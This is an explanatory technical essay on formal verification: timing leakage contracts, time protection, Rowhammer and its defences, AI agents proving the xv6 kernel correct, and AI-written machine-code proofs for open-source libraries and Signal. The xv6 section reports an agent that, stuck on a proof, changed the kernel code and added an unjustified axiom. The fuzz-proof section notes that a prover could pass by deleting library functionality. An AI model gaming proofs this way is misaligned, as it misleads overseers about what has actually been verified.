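At first they could not complete the proof, because the contract omitted a way that interrupts can leak secrets. When an interrupt occurs, the processor jumps to an address that the program has stored in a special register. If that address depends on a secret, so does the control flow after the interrupt. The contract therefore had to list writes to this register, and to another that controls which interrupts are enabled. Conoly and colleagues had overlooked the same leak in their proofs about constant-time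 software, which did not require them to consider it.

Lau and colleagues then combined the theorem with an automatic check of a compiled program for the Salsa20 cipher to get a single theorem about the circuit running that program. The contract is no longer part of the trusted computing base, because it is only an intermediate step in the proof. Users still have to trust, among other things, the model of memory, the description of what an attacker can see and a 200-line translator that produces the Verilog. The theorem covers timing in whole clock cycles but not power consumption.

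Larger processors now have proofs of functional correctness too. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) presents the first such proof for an out-of-order design with several cores, and AI agents did most of the proof work. But a processor could satisfy an ISA of this kind and still be vulnerable to Spectre. If agents can also do most of the work in proofs about timing, those proofs may quickly catch up with proofs of functional correctness.

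None of these proofs covers the processors in ordinary phones and servers. The makers keep those designs secret, so researchers can only test the finished chips. They generate pairs of inputs with equal contract traces, run them, and look for a difference that an attacker could measure. Reineke reports that such tests have exposed previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies the same idea to open designs, including BOOM, before manufacture.

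Manufacturers have begun to make some promises about timing. Arm and Intel offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V has an extension with a similar guarantee. These promises still allow speculation to affect timing, and Reineke considers it an open question how to express them precisely as contracts.

### Time protection

Leakage contracts leave each program responsible for its own secrets. An operating system could instead try to prevent programs from detecting each other's effects on shared hardware. *Time Protection* (2018) argues that kernels should do this just as they provide memory protection, and describes an implementation in seL4 for Arm and x86 processors.

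A kernel can divide some hardware between security domains, for instance by giving each domain its own part of a large cache. It has to clear whatever it can't divide before another domain runs. Clearing a cache may take longer when the cache holds more changed data, so the kernel also has to make every switch between domains take a fixed amount of time. But if a processor has a hidden predictor that the kernel can neither divide nor clear, the kernel cannot stop one domain from affecting another's timing through it.

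*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof should be possible if the hardware satisfies a suitable contract. The proof would need only a very abstract description of the shared hardware, not an exact model of how long everything takes.

The kernel itself can leave traces in the cache that depend on what the caller was doing, because it reads and writes its own memory when it handles a system call. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) therefore adds to the kernel's model a record of every address the kernel accesses. Verifiers then have to prove a few new invariants about this record and show that refinement preserves them, which they already know how to do.

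Under the resulting theorem, a kernel enforces time protection if its existing security proof still holds after the record is added. The researchers changed seL4 to match their specification, and their measurements agreed with the theory's predictions, but this is not a proof about seL4's C code.

Time protection wouldn't repair the beginner's password check, because the person timing that program is the person it answers.

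### When memory violates its specification

Nearly every program relies on memory to keep what was put there. Write m for the contents of memory. Verifiers usually assume that

read(write(m, a, v), a) = v, and

read(write(m, a, v), b) = read(m, b) whenever b ≠ a.

The first line means that a read returns the last value written to the same address. The second means that writing to one address does not change the value at any other. Reading does not change any values in this model.

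DRAM, a kind of computer memory, stores bits as electrical charges arranged in rows. A chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* explains that opening a row repeatedly causes electrical interference that can flip bits in adjacent rows. The chip refreshes every row periodically, but a bit can flip before the next refresh. So even reading one address many times can change the value at another, which the model rules out.

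Suppose the stored password is "kingdoms". Flipping one bit of the first letter turns "k" into "c" in ASCII. The verified password check now rejects "kingdoms" and accepts "cingdoms". If the flip happens after the check has compared the first letter but before it finishes, the invariant that the first i letters agree becomes false. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the program's own steps preserve the invariant.

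In a kernel, a flipped bit in a page table may give a program access to memory that belongs to another program or to the kernel. Proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality all depend on memory keeping its contents, so they provide little assurance about a machine under a Rowhammer attack.

A proof about the software cannot detect this, because it starts from the assumption about memory and never refers to a particular chip. The proof is the same whether the machine's chip is sound or faulty, so somebody has to test the chip to find out.

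If verifiers allow any bit of memory to flip at any time, any program can turn into any other, and they can't prove anything useful. They could instead assume that at most one bit is wrong in each word and prove that an error-correcting code repairs it, but the one-bit limit would be another assumption about the chip.

Rowhammer is harder than Spectre to repair by changing the specification. If the specification states that addresses leak, programmers can keep secrets out of addresses. But a warning that data may change when nearby memory is accessed heavily is almost useless to programmers who can't control what other programs do. Hardware designers have to restore the assumption that data stays the same until a program overwrites it.

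### Recent attacks

They have not yet managed this for all current memory. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zürich and Google announced an attack called Phoenix on DDR5, a recent generation of computer memory with built-in defences against Rowhammer. SecurityWeek reports that the attack worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest maker of DRAM, and could give an attacker full control of a computer in less than two minutes. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the team as saying it had proven that error correction inside the chips "does not stop RowHammer".

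According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, the researchers tested only one AMD platform and one manufacturer's memory, so the experiment doesn't show how well other makers' chips would resist the attack. GCVE's vulnerability record (2025) lists SK Hynix modules produced from 2021 to 2024. Owners can't easily repair these modules because the fault is in the chips.

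Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large neural networks, have their own DRAM. *GPUHammer* (Lin et al., 2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The bit flips reduced the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%.

A few flips can do so much harm because of how computers store a network's weights, the numbers it has learned. In a common 16-bit format, some bits represent an exponent, and flipping the highest of these turns 0.5 into 32,768. A weight that large can overwhelm everything else the network computes. A proof about the network would not rule this out, because it treats the weights as constants.

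Later attacks on GPUs did more than corrupt data. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites GPUBreach, which uses Rowhammer on a GPU to gain privileges, and GDDRHammer, which attacks other components from the GPU.

### Defences that count

The latest DDR5 specification includes a defence called per-row activation counting (PRAC). Each row has a counter that goes up by one whenever the chip opens the row. When a counter reaches an alert threshold, the chip signals the memory controller. The controller may carry on for up to 180 nanoseconds, then must pause while the chip refreshes the rows at risk.

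Let T be the Rowhammer threshold, the smallest number of openings that can flip a bit in a neighbouring row. *QPRAC* (2025) gives the basic requirement that N be no greater than T. The real requirement is a little stricter because, according to *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025), a row can be opened up to three more times between the alert and the pause. If only one row is under attack, its neighbours are safe as long as N + 3 is less than T. With T = 100, for instance, N could be at most 96.

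A real design needs a larger margin. Many rows may approach the threshold at once, and the chip deals with only a few at each pause, so the others may be opened more times while they wait. The specification lets manufacturers decide which rows go first, and a bad choice can make the defence insecure. *Loaded Dice* (2026) reports that two carefully analysed designs, QPRAC and MOAT, protect memory even when T is below 100.

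In effect, such an analysis is a refinement argument. The lower-level description is a chip whose bits may flip after T openings, together with the counters and pauses. The higher-level description is ordinary memory that keeps its contents. We can use an assumption about T to prove that a read returns the last value written, instead of assuming it.

But T is a physical quantity, and nobody can prove its value. *PRACtical* (2025) describes it as an estimated minimum. Engineers can measure how many openings it takes to flip bits in the chips they test, but another chip may be weaker. Memory cells also become more vulnerable as manufacturers shrink them, so an estimate for one generation may be too high for the next.

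In a related effect called RowPress, keeping a row open for a long time also disturbs its neighbours, so a bound based only on the number of openings could be too optimistic. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* tries to close a gap between experimental results on Rowhammer and RowPress and the predictions of device models. Until such models are reliable, a large safety margin is more useful than a precise calculation from a doubtful value of T.

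Counting also slows memory down. The chip has to read and update a counter every time it closes a row. *PRACtical* reports that this lengthens one step from 15 to 36 nanoseconds. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports that QPRAC and MOAT reduce performance by up to 10% on average. Another design, Chronus, stores the counters separately to avoid most of this delay, but it can use over 10% more energy.

*When Mitigations Backfire* shows that PRAC also creates a timing channel. Each refresh command that follows an alert stops all traffic on a memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. A program that shares the memory channel can detect this delay, which reveals something about how other programs are using memory.

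## The xv6 kernel proved against a detailed hardware model

Most of seL4's published assumptions concern the points where software meets hardware, such as assembly code, startup, address translation and devices that write directly to memory. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves a kernel correct in a model that includes all four. The kernel belongs to xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching, and its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. xv6 was not designed for verification. It runs on several cores at once, accepts interrupts during system calls and has a file system that is meant to survive power failures.

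### What the console may print

The main theorem concerns the console, the text terminal where a user types commands and sees the results. Roughly, it is

for every execution of the model that starts with this kernel and this disk, if the user types only commands of the permitted forms, then everything the console prints is legal.

If the user types "echo hello world", the legal responses are "hello world" and a few error messages, such as "exec echo failed", which can appear when the kernel runs out of memory. The power may fail at any moment. If the user stores the word "again" in a file, switches the machine off and on, and then searches the file for the letter "a", the console must show "again" or an error.

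The user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox. The console may then show anything until the next reboot, because the program could keep writing to it and even fake a command prompt. But the program can change only the open files it inherited, so the next session is fully specified again. If the user overwrites the command shell itself, the theorem no longer restricts the console, even after a reboot, though the kernel still maintains its own invariants.

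This short claim depends on nearly every part of the system. Before "hello world" appears, the kernel has to start up, repair the disk after any crash, load the right programs and translate their addresses. The theorem is about the compiled kernel and the compiled programs on the disk, so nobody has to trust a compiler.

Stating the theorem precisely takes 4,627 lines of definitions for the memory, devices, disk and console, and another 21,212 for the processor. Together they are almost four times as long as the kernel's source code, and a mistake in any of them could make the theorem misleading. But most of these lines are the official description of RISC-V, which other projects also use.

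### The machine in the model

The description of each core comes from RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA*, which is written in Sail, a language for defining exactly what a processor's instructions do. A tool translates the specification into Rocq. A single instruction takes many steps in this model. The core translates the instruction's address, fetches and decodes the instruction, may translate another address to read data, and checks for interrupts. Seven other cores can act between any two of these steps.

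Kaashoek and Zeldovich added the rest of the computer, including memory, two serial ports, an interrupt controller and a disk controller that uses direct memory access (DMA). In their model, the power can also fail between any two steps, which resets memory but leaves the disk's contents intact.

On a real machine, a core may hold its writes in a buffer, so other cores see them late. The model represents this with a log of all writes in order. Each core has a position in the log, and its reads must take account of every write up to that position. When a core reads an address, the model picks any position from there onwards and returns the address's latest value as of that position. A core always sees its own writes and, after reading a value, never reads an older one from the same address.

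For example, xv6's first core sets up the kernel's data and then sets a flag called "started" to 1, while the other cores wait for the flag. Suppose the last write to the data is at position 5 in the log and the write to the flag is at position 6. A core at position 4 may read the flag as of position 6 and get 1, then read the data as of position 4 and get the old contents. A fence instruction between the two reads moves the core's position up to 6, so the core then reads the new data. The verifiers could complete the proof only if the kernel had fences wherever it needed them.

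### Proofs that own part of the state

Eight cores and several devices can interleave their steps in far too many ways to check one by one. Concurrent separation logic avoids checking each interleaving by letting each proof own part of the machine's state. The assertion a ↦ v means that address a holds v and that only the owner of this assertion may read or write a. P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold of separate parts of the state. Two separate parts cannot both contain a, so a ↦ 1 ∗ a ↦ 2 is impossible.

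The logic's frame rule makes proofs modular:

if some code turns P into Q, then it turns P ∗ R into Q ∗ R.

A proof about an instruction therefore needs to mention only the registers and memory the instruction uses. Everything else, R, stays as it was.

Suppose two cores each add one to a counter that holds 5. Each core loads the number, adds one and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores, the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. A lock prevents this. It is a word in memory, l, that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. The invariant is

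either l ↦ 0 and the lock owns the counter, or l ↦ 1.

To take the lock, a core uses an instruction that writes 1 to l and returns the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 0, the lock owned the counter. The lock has to own the counter only while l is 0, so ownership now passes to the core's proof. If the old value was 1, the core's proof gains no ownership and the core tries again. While a core's proof owns the counter, no other core, interrupt handler or device can change it, because their proofs would need to own it too. The verifier can then reason about the three instructions as if nothing else were running. When the core frees the lock, its proof returns ownership of the counter to the lock.

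Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a framework called MachCSL that applies this method to the RISC-V model, using an existing separation logic called Iris. A processor never finishes running, so most of their theorems about kernel functions show that the machine can safely run forever from a function's first instruction, provided that it can safely run forever from the point where that function returns. The caller's proof has to establish that condition.

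An adequacy theorem then converts all the ownership proofs into a plain statement about the model's executions. To prove it, the verifiers had to show that the machine's starting state can supply all the ownership that the proofs assume. This requirement also catches specifications that no caller can satisfy, which are easy to write by mistake in this logic. For example, if a specification requires a caller to own the counter twice, anything proved about the function is worthless.

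### From instructions to processes and files

The proof of memory isolation covers any program a user might run. It starts with a core in user mode, with arbitrary values in its registers and arbitrary contents in the process's memory. For every instruction the core could fetch, the proof shows that either this invariant still holds afterwards or the core has jumped to the kernel's handler. By induction, the program cannot change memory outside its own pages, however long it runs. Checking every instruction revealed that one of them, WRS.NTO, lets an ordinary program put the core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but the verifiers had not expected it and had to extend the invariant.

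A process also runs as if it had a processor to itself, although the kernel may interrupt it and resume it on another core. When the kernel saves a process's registers, the kernel's proof shows that any core can restore them and safely continue the process. Proofs about programs can then refer to a process's registers, memory and open files without mentioning which core it is on.

The proof has to rebuild the abstraction of a file as a plain sequence of bytes. xv6 first writes changed blocks to a log on the disk (separate from the model's log of memory writes). It then writes a header listing those blocks, and finally copies them to their proper places. After a crash, it uses the header to finish the copying. The proof tracks two versions of the disk's contents. M includes the latest changes in memory, and D is what the disk would contain after recovery from a crash. D becomes equal to M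 the moment the header reaches the disk.

This works only if a crash can't leave a partly written header. Each block consists of two sectors, and the disk guarantees only that it writes each sector completely or not at all. But the header occupies the first 124 bytes of its block, all in one sector, so recovery finds either the old header or the new one.

### Plans from people, proofs from agents

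Reasoning at this level is extremely tedious, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had AI agents write the proofs, using Anthropic's Claude Code. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus computer rental. seL4's proof took about 20 person-years. The project produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq; tools generated about 330,000 and agents wrote the rest. This is about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4, although the total includes the framework and the proofs about user programs.

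The researchers designed the overall method and typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. They found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at choosing abstractions. For instance, the agents at first described everything in the file system in terms of bytes on the disk, and the specifications became unmanageable. The proofs succeeded after the researchers made the agents define files and directories.

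Towards the end, the researchers asked an agent to archive its finished projects. The agent replied that the crash theorem was still vacuous because it assumed that every reboot started with a fresh copy of the original disk. The agent had recorded this in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full.

The theorem is about one exact sequence of bytes, so recompiling the kernel breaks many proofs. Repairing them by hand would make the approach impractical. The researchers moved to a new xv6 version 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time.

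### Bugs in xv6

The project found eleven bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. One of them violated the file abstraction. If a program asked to write data from two pages of memory and the second page was invalid, the kernel copied the data from the first page into its cached copy of the file, then returned an error without logging the change. Programs that read the file saw the new bytes until the kernel reused that part of the cache, and then saw the old bytes again.

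Another bug was a race condition in file deletion. The kernel marked the file's record on disk as free before dropping its own reference to the record. Between those steps, a second process could reuse the record for a new file and then delete that file. The kernel would then fail to free the record, leaving it unusable until the next reboot. An agent trying to prove that file creation worked got stuck because of this bug. On one attempt it changed the kernel's code to make the proof easier, and on another it added an axiom that assumed what it could not prove. The researchers noticed the axiom in an automatically generated list of every axiom the main theorem depended on.

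The researchers found a bug in the serial port code only when they combined two proofs. Kernel messages and program output took separate paths, which protected the port's queue with different locks. Each path was correct by itself, but the adequacy theorem failed because the same queue could not belong to both locks. On a real machine, the queue could overflow.

Testing had missed one bug because the test machine departed from the RISC-V standard. Page tables contain bits that record whether a program has used or changed each page. The standard requires software to update these bits unless the kernel switches on automatic updates. xv6 never switched them on, but people had tested it only on QEMU, an emulator that does so by default.

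### When the trusted description is wrong

The verifiers also got stuck on a proof about page tables, and this time the fault was in the Sail description of the processor. It allowed the following sequence:

1. Core 1 reads a valid page-table entry and prepares a copy with the "accessed" bit set.
2. The kernel, running on core 2, clears the entry to take the page away.
3. Core 1 writes its copy back, which makes the entry valid again.

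A program could then use a page that the kernel had already reassigned. The written standard for this feature, *Hardware Updating of PTE A/D Bits* (2023), already required the update to be atomic, meaning that nothing can come between the read and the write, so the formal model was wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich submitted a correction, and the model's developers agreed that the problem was real.

This fault was fairly safe because it made the modelled processor behave worse than the standard allows. A proof has to cover everything the model can do, so an extra bad behaviour makes the proof fail, and people look for the reason. Leaving out something that real processors do is more dangerous, because the proof may then succeed for a kernel that fails on a real machine.

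The first version of the paper, from September 2026, had a gap of this kind. RISC-V lets a processor keep old copies of instructions after the memory that held them has changed, but the model did not include this. xv6 loaded new programs into reused memory without telling the processor to discard its old copies, so a core could execute instructions from an earlier program. A proof could reveal this bug only after the researchers added these copies to the model.

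They found a second fault when they had an agent port the project from Rocq to Lean. In Sail, evaluating "A and B" stops after A if A is false, but the tool that translates Sail into Lean produced code that always evaluated both. If A checked whether an action was allowed and B carried it out, the Lean version of the processor would have carried out the action even when the check failed. Even if Lean had correctly checked every proof about this version, the results would have been about the wrong processor. The Rocq translation did not have this fault, but the tool that produced it is also part of the trusted computing base.

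### Testing the model against hardware

To see how well their model fits other versions of the machine, the researchers ran 77 short programs on QEMU, on a VisionFive 2 board with a real RISC-V chip, and on a simulation of the CVA6 processor design, leaving out tests of devices that a machine lacked. Each program left its results in a page of memory, and the researchers tried to prove in Rocq that the model could produce the same page. For a race between cores, this meant finding an order of steps that led to the observed result. The theorem covers everything the model can do, so it is more likely to apply to a real machine if the model can do everything the machine does.

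The tests exposed 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk handled requests in the order they arrived, but QEMU's sometimes did not. The researchers changed the model and had to revise the proof of the disk driver. Their original memory model let every core see each write immediately. QEMU, running on an x86 computer, gave results that were impossible in that model, and the researchers later replaced the model with the log of writes. The real chip kept executing old instructions after a program had overwritten them, which QEMU never did.

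One discrepancy remains in the Sail description of the TLB, the core's store of recent address translations. Sail gives each address only one possible slot, so a new translation can force out an old one. In one test, QEMU kept a translation that the model discarded. A kernel that fails to clear an old translation might therefore be safe in the model but unsafe on a processor that keeps it longer. xv6 is probably not affected, because its proof requires the translations in the TLB to agree with the page table.

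Such tests can only sample a machine's behaviour, and the machines used for comparison have faults too. In June 2026 a developer proposed a patch for QEMU, *target/riscv* (2026), because the emulator updated page-table entries without first checking whether the memory protection settings allowed it. The chip on the VisionFive 2 board can't update the accessed and dirty bits itself, so it couldn't be used to check whether the corrected Sail description matches real hardware.

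Engineers can check a processor's design more thoroughly before manufacture. *rvsail*, an open-source tool, automatically derives checks from the Sail description and applies them to five RISC-V cores. It can prove that a single operation, such as one step of an encryption algorithm, is correct for all inputs, but for whole cores it searches only executions of limited length.

### Comparison with earlier kernel proofs

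xv6's proof removes several of seL4's assumptions, but seL4 has proofs of some properties that xv6 lacks.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Checked by translation validation in some configurations | Not trusted |
| Assembly and startup code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| TLB | Assumed to be managed correctly | Included in the model |
| DMA | Assumed absent or well behaved | Included for the disk controller |
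| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| System calls always finish | Proved | Not proved |
| No leaks between programs | Proved in some configurations, except for timing | Not proved |

Other projects made different compromises. CertiKOS, an earlier verified kernel, runs on several cores, but according to Kaashoek and Zeldovich its model leaves out DMA and the way hardware reads page tables. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues based Hyperkernel on xv6, but redesigned the interface to avoid unbounded loops so that the solver Z3 could do the proofs automatically. They verified the compiler's intermediate code, not the final machine code, so the rest of the compilation still has to be trusted. They also limited Hyperkernel to a single processor.

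xv6's theorem restricts what the console may print but does not require it to print anything. A kernel that stopped responding would satisfy it. Running xv6 on QEMU shows that it does respond, at least in the cases people try. The proof also makes the kernel take its spinlocks (locks on which a core waits in a loop) in a fixed order, which prevents one common kind of deadlock, but there is no general theorem about progress.

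The memory model is also stricter than the RISC-V standard. Without fences, cores in the model may see writes late and read them out of order, but each core's writes enter the log in the order it made them. The standard lets a processor reorder writes too. On a processor that does, a second core could see "started" change to 1 before the data was ready, even with a fence between its reads, unless the first core also had a fence between its writes. The theorem does not show that xv6 has every fence it would need on such a processor.

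Finally, the theorem does not rule out one process learning another's secrets. For instance, the specification allows requests for memory to fail but does not limit when, so one process could signal to another by using up the machine's memory and then freeing it. Ruling this out would require a specification that limits when requests may fail and a proof that compares executions, as seL4's confidentiality proof does.

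## Machine-code proofs written by AI: 123 open-source libraries and Signal

The kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified with AI agents is mainly used for teaching. In autumn 2026, two larger projects used AI to write proofs about compiled code from widely used software. Anthropic and the start-up Theorem worked on 123 open-source libraries, and Google DeepMind worked on the encryption in the messaging app Signal.

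### Turning a test into a theorem

Proving a program correct requires a specification, which few open-source projects have. Many do have fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Each test has a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these harnesses continuously for open-source projects.

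Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude turned such tests into proofs. The project covered 239 entry points, each of them a harness for one of the 123 libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, set out the procedure:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single RISC-V executable. For C and C++ code it also inserts checks called sanitizers, which make the program crash if it touches memory it shouldn't or runs into undefined behaviour.
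2. A tool combines the executable with Theorem's models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. Nobody writes any of it by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new statement for the patched executable, and Claude proves that one.

The statement is roughly

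for every input shorter than 64 MB, and for every memory layout and every response from the operating system that the model allows, the program terminates normally.

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Unlike xv6's theorem, this theorem also rules out endless loops, though it does not limit how long the program takes. The size limit is a parameter, and raising it requires regenerating the statement and repeating the proof.

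A typical executable has about 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 33 lines per instruction, compared with about 180 for xv6. OpenNET puts the whole project at about 180 million lines, while the software researcher Alperen Keles puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). At 600,000 lines each, 239 proofs would come to 143 million, so Keles's figure perhaps includes drafts and proofs that Claude had to redo after a patch.

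During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. The size limit therefore matters, because the theorem would not cover a bug that needs 65 MB of input.

A prover that can change the program can most easily prove that a library never crashes by deleting all of its functionality. The specification would have accepted an empty library, so the project had to guard against this. It penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for audit.

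### Crashing and being wrong

The no-crash theorem restricts how the program ends but not what it computes. It allows a decompression program that ignores its input and produces an empty file, or one that silently gets every tenth byte wrong, because neither crashes.

The theorem is still valuable because the sanitizers turn many of the memory errors that attackers exploit into crashes. Proving that no input crashes the program therefore proves that no input triggers any error the sanitizers catch.

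Some harnesses also check results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the theorem excludes failed assertions, which are conditions a programmer has told the program to check as it runs. Suppose a harness compresses its input x, decompresses the result and stops with an error if it doesn't get x back. A proof that this harness never fails establishes

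decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every x within the size limit. This is much stronger than not crashing, but it still leaves a lot open. If both functions returned their input unchanged, the equation would hold, although nothing would get smaller and neither function could exchange files with any other program. People mostly decompress files that somebody else's software compressed, and the equation doesn't cover those.

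For that, they need a theorem about the file format. Claude proved one for the Linux kernel's copy of zlib, a compression library. According to OpenNET, the proof shows that this code conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines zlib's format. A decompressor that always returned an empty file would not meet such a specification.

People must write stronger specifications and check whether they are right, which is work that the fuzz harnesses avoided. The same project included an interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof could not show that the description was accurate, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving about 850 disagreements, which OpenNET describes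 as known edge cases. This is a good result, but random programs may not resemble the ones people write.

### A proof about one client

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications at all. A harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in one fixed order, so the theorem covers only that sequence, and other programs may call the library quite differently.

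They illustrate this with an invented library for reading a stream of data in pieces. In simplified form, its reading function is

```
read(h, buffer, length):
    if h.pos >= h.size: return 0
    if length > h.size: length = h.size
    copy length bytes from h.data + h.pos to buffer
    h.pos = h.pos + length
    return length
```

h.pos records how far the program has read. The third line should limit the length to the number of bytes remaining, h.size − h.pos, but it uses the size of the whole stream instead. Suppose a stream has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read is correct and leaves h.pos at 40. On the second, 40 is less than 64, so the function copies 40 bytes when only 24 remain. The last 16 come from memory past the end of the stream.

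The library's fuzz harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. On the first read h.pos is always zero, so the two limits are the same and the mistake has no effect. The harness provably never crashes on any input, even though the library has a memory error that any ordinary program would trigger.

To see how much of each library the harnesses use, Lim and colleagues counted the functions that a library offers to other programs and the share of them that appear in the harness. They did this for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. The average was 22.1%. They also had AI agents write new harnesses that call far more of each library, and these averaged 89.3%. Some of the better-known libraries show how widely the figures vary:

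| Library | Purpose | Existing fuzz harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | Reading JSON data | 6.5% | 100.0% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| zstd | Compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |

These percentages probably make the original proofs look weaker than they are. Developers aim their fuzz tests at the functions that process data from strangers, and one call to a parser can run most of a library's dangerous code. But the invented example would score 100% on this measure and still have the bug, because the harness calls all three of its functions and coverage doesn't measure the order or repetition of calls.

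The new harnesses treat the input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an operation (such as opening, reading or closing a stream) and its argument. The harness skips any operation that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof that the harness never crashes would then cover every sequence of calls it can produce.

Such a proof is harder because it must cover sequences of any length. Like the password check, it needs an invariant that every operation preserves. For the stream library, the invariant is that h.pos never exceeds h.size. A correct read preserves it, but the faulty one can raise h.pos to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes, so the proof would fail and reveal the bug. Lim and colleagues have not proved their harnesses and have published them as a challenge. They report that testing the libraries with the new harnesses, even without a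 proof, exposed new bugs, which is better evidence for their argument than an invented example.

Lim and colleagues describe a proof about such a harness as a proof about "every well-behaved client". Their example harness does not cover every such client. It stores the length of a stream in one byte, so no stream can be longer than 255 bytes, and it never keeps two streams open at once, though they elsewhere count doing so as legitimate use. A proof about this harness would not rule out a bug that confused two open streams. The harness would make a much better specification than the original, but people would still have to read it and ask what it leaves out.

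### Which machine code?

Keles thinks proofs about machine code are a good way to reduce how much people have to trust. As with xv6, the trusted computing base no longer includes the compiler. One model of the processor also replaces the separate mathematical models that proofs about source code need for C, C++, Rust and every other language.

In exchange, people have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. A program depends on Linux for memory, files and input, so the Linux model has to include everything that Linux might do in response to the program's requests. For instance, Linux may return fewer bytes than a program tried to read. If the model omitted this, a program might be proved correct and still crash when it happens. People also have to trust Rocq, the OCaml compiler used to build it, and the computer that runs the check.

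xv6's proof included the kernel, whereas here Linux is an assumption. The two kinds of proof could eventually meet, if somebody proved that a kernel treats its programs as the process model requires. Nickolai Zeldovich worked on both projects, but Linux is vastly larger than xv6.

OpenNET lists what the models leave out, including programs with more than one thread, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour. Most programs on ordinary computers use dynamic linking, which means they load shared libraries when they start instead of containing their own copies. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, not RISC-V.

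This greatly weakens the argument about compilers. We no longer have to trust the compiler for the RISC-V executable that Claude studied. But the theorem doesn't apply to the copy of libexpat on somebody's laptop, which is different machine code, compiled separately. Any conclusion about that copy assumes that both compilations preserved the behaviour that matters. The bug fixes carry over more easily, because they are changes to the source code that everyone compiles.

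The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have begun to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete 64-bit x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic and V12 started in mid-September and announced the result on 30 October.

Much of the difficulty comes from code that runs before the program's own. A simple C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many different instructions during startup as one with musl, the smaller library used in the RISC-V project. Glibc also chooses among several versions of common functions to suit the processor. On the machine that Zellic modelled, the version that compares two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps for musl's version on RISC-V.

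According to the theorem, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. The program may crash during startup, but the theorem limits what it can print first. The theorem also assumes that the processor is the same model as in Zellic's development machine and that requests to Linux for memory never fail. Zellic has extended proofs to the processors people use, but the executable is still statically linked and single-threaded, unlike most programs.

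### Signal

Signal's users rely on the abstraction of a private conversation, in which only the two participants can read the messages. Cryptographers have studied Signal's protocol for years, but a program can implement a sound protocol incorrectly.

For example, Signal derives a new key for each message and deletes the old ones, so that somebody who steals a phone can't use its current keys to decrypt earlier messages that they intercepted. Write c for the current secret and F for a function that nobody can run backwards. For each message the program calculates

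(c′, k) = F(c),

encrypts the message with k, then replaces c with c′ and erases k. If a programmer forgets the erasure, every message still arrives and decrypts correctly, so ordinary tests succeed. The compiler can introduce the same fault. Compilers often remove a write to memory that the program never reads again, and erasing a key is exactly such a write. CompCert's theorem would permit this, since the program's inputs and outputs stay the same. A proof about the machine code could detect it, provided that the specification considers an attacker who reads the phone's memory.

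On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) that its AlphaProof Code agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections "down to machine instructions". The result is narrower than that title suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover selected security guarantees for a harness, a small compiled program that uses Signal's library, libsignal, to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. They leave out parts of libsignal, such as group conversations, and the rest of the app.

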